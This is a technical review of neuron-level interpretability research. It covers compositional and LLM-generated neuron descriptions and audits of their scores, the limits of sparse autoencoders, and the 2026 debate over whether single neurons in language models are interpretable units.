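"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses logical formulas of concepts to describe the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network. The average intersection over union (IoU) between the regions where a neuron is active and the regions that match its formula rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was to be expected, because a longer formula can always match the same images at least as well. Even 0.099 is a loose fit, equivalent to two regions of equal size sharing 18% of their area.

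The longer formulas corrected some labels. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same neuron lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they also fired on unrelated things. The 88 meaningful neurons fell into three groups:

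- 50 had formulas made of related words, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 responded to something that Broden has no word for. One formula was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and what these share is vertical rails.
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

For the second group, the formula only lists places where the real pattern appears. A person still has to work out the pattern.

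The method also exposed shortcuts in a network that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. One neuron fires when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", or when it contains "sits" and the first sentence does not. This neuron pushes the network towards predicting "contradiction", and the training data often has words like these in contradictory pairs. A ranking of input features could show that "sits" affected a prediction, but not that its effect depends on which sentence contains it.

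Easily described neurons are not always a sign of a good network. The scene network was more accurate when neurons with high-scoring formulas fired (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network was less accurate when such neurons fired (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that judging contradictions properly takes more than a few word tests, so a neuron that a short formula describes well probably relies on a shortcut.

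### A guaranteed search for the best formula

A search that keeps only ten candidates can discard the start of the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. It discards the partial formula if this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach.

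On the full Broden vocabulary, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly the same as the original method. Checking every formula would have taken an estimated 400 million hours. The search is still much slower for long formulas and for neurons that match no concept well.

The older search had returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Where the formulas differed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network, and the gains in the others were no larger. The low scores are therefore mostly not due to the search.

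Formulas with the same score can suggest different things about a neuron. For one neuron, the older search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate the neuron. The data contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing supports this. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

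*Network Dissection* and its successors also needed people to label the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) instead uses another model to mark the concepts in the images, and users can add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. The vocabulary is therefore no longer fixed, but the descriptions depend on how well the second model recognises each concept.

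### Descriptions written by language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, dropped the list of concepts and had GPT-4 write the descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 excerpts of text with the neuron's activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and a set of excerpts without activations, and ask it to predict the activation for each token. This step is called simulation.
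3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations *âᵢ* and the real ones *aᵢ*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

The team described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

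Later work made the process cheaper and applied it to learned directions, which are combinations of neurons that a second network extracts from the activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two simpler tests. In detection, a language model decides whether the description applies to an excerpt. In fuzzing, the model decides whether marked tokens in the excerpt fit the description. Each test needs one yes-or-no answer per excerpt instead of a number for every token. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million learned directions in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

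### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the description. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit.

Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron was supposed to respond to four-digit years, but it fired on "1959" and not on "2003".

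The high scores came from the choice of test excerpts. Each score used only ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is only 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

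The same sampling would fail in the example with dogs and wolves. A random sample of five of the 1,000 photographs contains no wolf about four times in five, so "dog" usually makes no mistakes. The sample contains no animal other than a dog or wolf about one time in three, so even "animal" often looks perfect.

Even a description with good precision and recall would show only what the neuron responds to. OpenAI points out that a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Telling these apart requires an intervention. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons, they found little or no sign that the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied.

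### Sanity checks for scoring methods

Researchers have used many different scores for descriptions, often without explaining the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of them with two simple checks. Both start with a correct description and a list of the inputs it applies to:

- In the missing labels test, they removed half of the inputs from the list at random. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the neuron that also fires on wolves.
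- In the extra labels test, they doubled the list with random inputs. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal".

A useful score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often selected scores fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several image and language networks. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and in a simulation with ideal neurons.

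| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |

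F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Eleven scores failed, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

Recall can't fall when a description becomes broader, so it always fails the extra labels test. This is a serious problem because people are commonly asked whether a description fits the top-activating examples, which measures only recall. Accuracy fails because it can stay high for a bad description when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on 10 of 100,000 inputs, a description that covers those 10 and another 10 by mistake is still 99.99% accurate, even though half of the inputs it covers are wrong. Most of the other failures also involve neurons that rarely fire.

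The two rows for correlation use the same formula. Correlation passes both tests when measured on all inputs, but fails both when measured on the strongest activations plus a random sample, as Bills and colleagues did. This supports the explanation that Huang and colleagues gave for their audit.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested these scores on neurons whose function is known, mostly output neurons that stand for a named class. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outranks every wrong one, correlation reached 0.88 on all inputs but only 0.66 on top and random inputs. IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and recall 0.67. Hidden neurons have less clear-cut functions than output neurons, so a score that does well in this test could still do badly on them.

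### Testing descriptions on generated images

A description of an image neuron can also serve as a prompt for an image generator, which supplies new test images at little cost. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use this in a three-step method:

1. Select neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. Take the top 20 images for each.
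2. Crop the images to the region where the neuron fires and group the crops by similarity. For each group, choose the two concepts from a list that fit best according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.
3. Generate images of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

This share is called the activation rate. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the method discarded "small round beards".

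In a network for classifying photographs, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP. The comparison is unfair because Ji and colleagues first discarded the descriptions that scored below average. With those descriptions included, the rate was 72.9%. The selection of neurons in the first step may also raise the rate. On satellite images, which image generators imitate badly, the final rate fell to 75.5%.

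The activation rate is a form of precision, so it can't show that a description is too narrow. If the neuron for dogs and wolves went through all three steps, its top 20 images would contain only dogs, and grouping them might separate breeds but couldn't reveal the wolves. Nearly 100% of the generated dog images would activate the neuron, so "dog" would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues note that every test based only on generated examples has this bias. Generated images work well for rejecting wrong descriptions, but finding what a description leaves out requires real inputs that activate the neuron, including those that activate it only weakly.

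### High scores without reading the description

A description's score should depend on what the description says. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked this with rules that use only information about how the test was put together, not the description or the text.

Neuronpedia, a public website, stores fuzzing tests for learned directions in GPT-2. In these tests, excerpts that should get a "no" had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those that should get a "yes" had 1.9. A rule that counts marks, given the number on the "no" excerpts, got 96.9% right (averaged over the two kinds of excerpt), compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions. A second rule, which needs only the marks, got 90.2% right on 500 new learned directions, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

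The GPT-2 XL neurons have a similar problem. The published files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all other tokens gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this method. But the result shows how much of the score comes from separating strong excerpts from random ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Naming the right topic in a description is a legitimate way to gain this part of the score.

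The language models may still have used the descriptions despite these shortcuts. When Chen removed the differences in marking, one language model's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. In another test, on excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had the description of a different learned direction. There is no evidence that the shortcuts led to wrong rankings in published comparisons, although the test for this was too weak to rule it out.

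Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best result from a rule that ignores the description. A score of 0.84 means little if counting marks gives 0.97. Chen also recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, marking both kinds of excerpt in the same way, and reporting separately how well the predictions identify tokens within an excerpt.

### Where automated descriptions go wrong

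A low score can mean that the language model wrote a bad description or that no good description exists. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface to tell these cases apart. Three experts used it to sort 16,384 learned directions from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each direction, they saw three descriptions from different language models and examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest.

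| Category | Meaning | Share (range over three experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the shared pattern | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no clear pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions miss a shared spelling or word part | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The descriptions miss a shared topic or tone | 1.5–4.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two directions divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

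Noisy activation accounted for at least 83% of the failures for every expert. A better language model can't fix these failures because the activations have no clear pattern to describe. The automated scores often failed to reveal this noise. A procedure that used only scores and fixed thresholds labeled 58% of the noisy directions in a reference sample "well explained".

The percentages are rough. Each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 directions by hand, and a classifier trained on the expert's choices sorted the rest with much lower accuracy. One member of the team labelled the reference sample with help from a language model, so it reflects that person's view of the categories. "Noisy" may also include directions that respond to several clear but unrelated patterns. Still, all three experts agreed that noise was the main failure. The study covered only learned directions,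 so it is an open question whether the same is true of single neurons.

### Starting from the concept

All of these methods start with a neuron and look for a description. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) instead starts with a concept and measures how strongly each neuron responds to it. The concepts are parts of Python, such as the "for" loop, and the network is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code.

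The method generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains real "for" loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Set C is ordinary code, which provides each neuron's usual average *μ₀* and spread *σ₀* at that kind of position. After rescaling every activation *x* to *z* = (*x* − *μ₀*)/*σ₀*, the neuron's response to the loop is

$$\text{response} = \text{mean of } z \text{ over A} - \text{mean of } z \text{ over B}$$

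Suppose a neuron's activation has a spread of 0.5 on ordinary code, and averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on the word "for" elsewhere. Its response is (4.5 − 3.5)/0.5 = 2, so the loop itself raises the activation by twice the usual spread. Someone who looked only at top-activating examples might not notice that part of the activation comes from the word alone.

Top-activating examples also don't show how much a neuron's response would change with different inputs. Wilam generates the prompts twice, with the same basic loops in different surrounding code, and uses the difference between the two sets of responses as a unit of noise. As a further check, shuffling the labels A and B should make the response disappear. Changing the mix of surrounding code, such as the amount of nesting, shifted the responses by a median of 2.34 noise units, so the same neurons can appear to respond differently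 to a loop in another kind of program.

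## Should the unit of explanation be a neuron or a learned direction?

Polysemantic neurons, which fire on several things that seem unrelated, have no good short description. The best-known one, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, and the low scores of most automated descriptions, led many researchers to turn from single neurons to learned directions, which combine many neurons. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued for returning to single neurons.

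### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here **x** lists the activations of *n* neurons, **f***ⱼ* is the direction for concept *j*, and *aⱼ* is how strongly that concept is present. There are many more concepts (*m*) than neurons (*n*), but most *aⱼ* are zero for any one input.

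Suppose two neurons have to represent cats, cars and poems. Each concept can have its own direction of length 1, at 120° to the other two: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for poems. A later ReLU neuron can measure a concept by using the concept's direction as its weights.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Poem reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
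| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poem | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neurons represent three concepts as directions, a concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out, so the scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a simple meaning, since the second neuron's activation rises for cars and falls for poems, but an analyst who knows the three directions can read the network easily.

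Directions can overlap less when there are more neurons. Two random directions across 100 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.1, compared with −0.5 in the example, so thousands of concepts can share those neurons. The small overlaps still add up, and with 20 concepts present they cause a typical error of about 0.4 in each reading.

Whether a network needs superposition depends on how many neurons it has. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) analyses a model in which each input contains only a few distinct concepts and activations can't be negative. The best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons. Otherwise, it spreads concepts over many neurons in a way that keeps them recoverable.

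### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the directions from the activations alone. It has two steps:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations **x** into a longer list **z**, with one number for each entry in a dictionary of directions. The decoder adds up the entries in those proportions to produce **x̂**, a reconstruction of **x**. The columns of *W*₍dec₎ are the learned directions. Training minimises

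$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of **z**, which favors using few directions at once, and *λ* sets its weight. The dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many directions as there are activations in the list.

If neurons look incoherent because of superposition, an SAE should fix this by giving each concept its own entry. Early results were encouraging. SAEs on small language models found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

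But the loss favours short descriptions, which may not be the true ones. When the example contains both a cat and a car, the correct code is **z** = (1, 1, 0), which has a penalty of 2*λ*. A dictionary with a fourth entry for "cat and car", (0.5, 0.87), can reproduce the same activations with a single 1 and a penalty of only *λ*. If cats and cars often appear together, training favours the extra entry even though the network has no such concept.

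### Directions known in advance

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, then compared each true direction with the closest learned one.

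In one version, all directions were equally common. In the other, more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in one in 16 samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

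With realistic frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which is normally considered a decent reconstruction, but they recovered almost only the most frequent directions. An SAE user who saw only the explained variance would not have known that most of the less frequent directions were missing.

This test suits SAEs because the superposition hypothesis is true of the data by construction. TopK's near-perfect score in the easier version also shows that the activations there held enough information to recover the directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries for each sample and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK enforces the limit only on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. If so, a better SAE design could fix the problem. The low recovery of rare directions is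 harder to fix, because an entry that is active once in 300,000 samples contributes almost nothing to the loss.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds whose training was restricted, using real activations. One kept its dictionary of directions fixed at random values. Another let each direction move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The third kept the encoder weights random, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. The main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 2B.

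| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties of the text from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score comes from a language model that uses a description to predict whether the direction will be active. If directions that stayed close to their random starting points score 0.87, then a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that training made the directions match the network's own concepts.

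However, a partly random direction can still have a learned component large enough to carry meaning. If the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, for example, its learned component is 0.6 times its length. When only the dictionary is fixed, the encoder still learns when each entry should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the SAEs. This is consistent with Chen's finding that a rule that ignores the description can beat a language model on similar tests.

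### Retraining, benchmarks and the defence

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that when SAEs were trained on the same activations from different random seeds, only about 30% of the directions recurred. The other 70% could still describe something real, just as two maps can divide the same country into different regions. But we can't call such a direction "the network's concept of X", because a second SAE should find the network's real concepts too.

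Researchers also compare SAEs with each other on a standard set of tests called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of these tests and recommends dropping two because they performed so badly. Both involve switching off selected directions and checking whether the right information disappears. At some settings, SAEs' scores on these two tests fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

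The other four tests were usable but noisy. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, and on many measures a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable test was a version of the text-property test that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

Chanin's noise estimates also apply to the table above, because they come from the same layer of the same model as the main comparison. A difference in interpretability score between two single runs must be at least 0.016 to count as reliable. The trained SAE's lead of 0.03 is nearly twice that, so it is probably real but small. On the test of changing one fact without changing others, the threshold is 0.004, so the partly random SAE's lead of 0.01 may be real too.

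An older objection is that SAEs leave out information the model needs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction at a single layer usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often missed this because they reported the loss on a linear scale, where the damage looks small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the criticism seemed right, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. He added that nobody knew how to evaluate their quality.

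This defence is reasonable for an analyst who uses SAEs to get ideas and then tests them on the network itself, because a direction found by only one SAE can still lead the analyst to a real behaviour. But the defence doesn't justify treating an SAE's dictionary as an inventory of what the network has learned.

### Neurons in disguise

Transluce, a research lab, continued to study single neurons. In 2024 it published automated descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which scored slightly better on its own metric than descriptions written by people. It then examined the argument that computations are spread across too many neurons to trace usefully. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. With a suitable method for estimating each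 neuron's effect, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE directions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) adds that, for subject-verb agreement, the two kinds of circuit were also about equally faithful.

These neurons belong to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons in each layer of a language model. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts a whole MLP's output from its input using a large dictionary of rarely active units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of these units are copies of single neurons. Each copy reads from the same direction as its neuron, writes to the same direction, and is active at the same times. The strongest neurons also explained most of the MLP's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's units.

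The remaining transcoder units changed from one training seed to the next and did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Perhaps the parts of a learned dictionary that reappear after retraining are mostly the neurons themselves, although nobody seems to have checked this for the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose studied. The same paper also provides the best evidence in favor of learned directions, because the unstable units represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents.

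### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made the much bigger claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the original evidence. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped to popularise the superposition hypothesis and co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 work on neuron descriptions, which found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

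Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons, as if the network were using their spare capacity to store cars. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, which would mean the network wasn't storing it there, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

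The final layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons, which also seemed to confirm superposition. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the arbitrary mixtures that the superposition hypothesis would predict.

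The essay proposes that neurons in language models acquire new triggers by branching out from old ones, a process it calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated to anyone who didn't see the steps between them. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

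A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in current language models multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, after passing the first through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The second sum can be negative, so the neuron can fire strongly in either direction. Counting these two directions, or poles, separately is sensible, but it makes the 90% less decisive. The two neurons in the example with cats, cars and poems have four poles. Three respond to a single concept each, and the negative pole of neuron 1 responds to two. By Cammarata's count that network is 75% clean, even though it was designed to be in superposition. With many more concepts per neuron, superposition would make most poles messy, so the audit is still evidence against an extreme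 version of the hypothesis.

"Related" is also a flexible standard. Many chains between randomly chosen triggers would make sense in hindsight, as the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" does. Cammarata's observation of neurons during training is better evidence, because it shows the order in which the triggers appeared. A blind test would also help, in which raters could judge how closely triggers are related without knowing which sets come from real neurons and which from random pairings.

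### Removing 92% of the activations

In November, Cammarata's colleagues reported more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLPs consist of many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token and raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

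The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If it starts at 2 (in natural-log units), a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. The same average rise could come entirely from one token in a hundred, where the probability of the correct token would drop by a factor of about 330. Tigges and colleagues also report that putting back "double-negative" activations restores reasoning, which implies that some of the discarded activations mattered to it. These activations, for which both weighted sums are negative, are presumably small and among the first discarded, because SiLU keeps the first factor above −0.28.

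In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 92.2% figure excludes one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The reply also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

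| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Each of those neurons could still have a clear meaning, so the table doesn't refute Cammarata, but it shows that clear neurons alone would not make an explanation readable. A list of 286,000 active neurons for a single token is too long to follow, as are the sets of thousands of rules that DeepRED produced.

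Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of the apparent selectivity. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

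### Descriptions tested against random text

Research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second language model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy "vs random text". This comparison is easy because random text contains few near misses. If a neuron fires only on "Colorado" and 2% of random passages mention a US state, the description "US states" is 99% accurate on an even mix of Colorado passages and random ones. On passages about Texas or Ohio, it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires every time. The 95% therefore shows only that the descriptions name the right general topic.

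It is also a poor guide to how the descriptions would perform on ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, a judge that misclassifies 5% of both firing and non-firing passages will give about 50 incorrect "yes" answers for every correct one.

In the first of two more demanding tests, the team removed a neuron's activations, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which is a smaller share of the total damage. The result is still better evidence than the 95%, because the simulated values had to work inside the network. In the second test, text written with the help of the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like tests on generated images,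 this can't show what a description leaves out.

All of these results hold best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better a description predicts its activation. They place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were truly polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

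Weak activations seem to broaden a neuron's topic more than they add unrelated ones. Cammarata reports that a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. The number of topics a neuron appears to represent therefore depends on which activations the analyst counts. Many weak activations can also matter together, even if each one looks dispensable.

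High scores also need to be compared with those of arbitrary directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs, rankings of input features and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines, which earlier work on neuron descriptions often lacked. Bau and colleagues had already shown for an image network that random mixtures of neurons match far fewer concepts than the neurons do. Such a comparison can show that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, but not that they are better than directions trained to be interpretable, which is the point in dispute.

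### Critics and commercial interests

According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much.

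Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A neuron's label describes when it fires. Explaining the model's behaviour also requires knowing how hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons work together, and the essay contains far less about that. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

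testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the choice of test data. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope of anticipating behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Measurements on ordinary text show how neurons behave on ordinary text, and a neuron with one role there could have another in a situation that the corpus doesn't contain.

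Everyone who wrote the November paper, including Cammarata, works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore benefits if people believe that networks are easy to read. The company previously backed learned directions. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced an interface built on SAEs, but Goodfire had withdrawn the interface by February 2026. The commercial interest is a good reason to look for replications, and some of the best support for neurons as the unit of explanation comes from outside the company.

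### What a neuron writes

An MLP neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all the layers read from and write to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one of a pair of studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what this vector does to the output as well as what makes the neuron fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). Without this shared effect, the neuron would look polysemantic. The existing automated description, which is based on when the neuron fires, does not mention "John".

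In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measurement tests the superposition hypothesis more directly than counting a neuron's triggers, because later layers receive only the neuron's output. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

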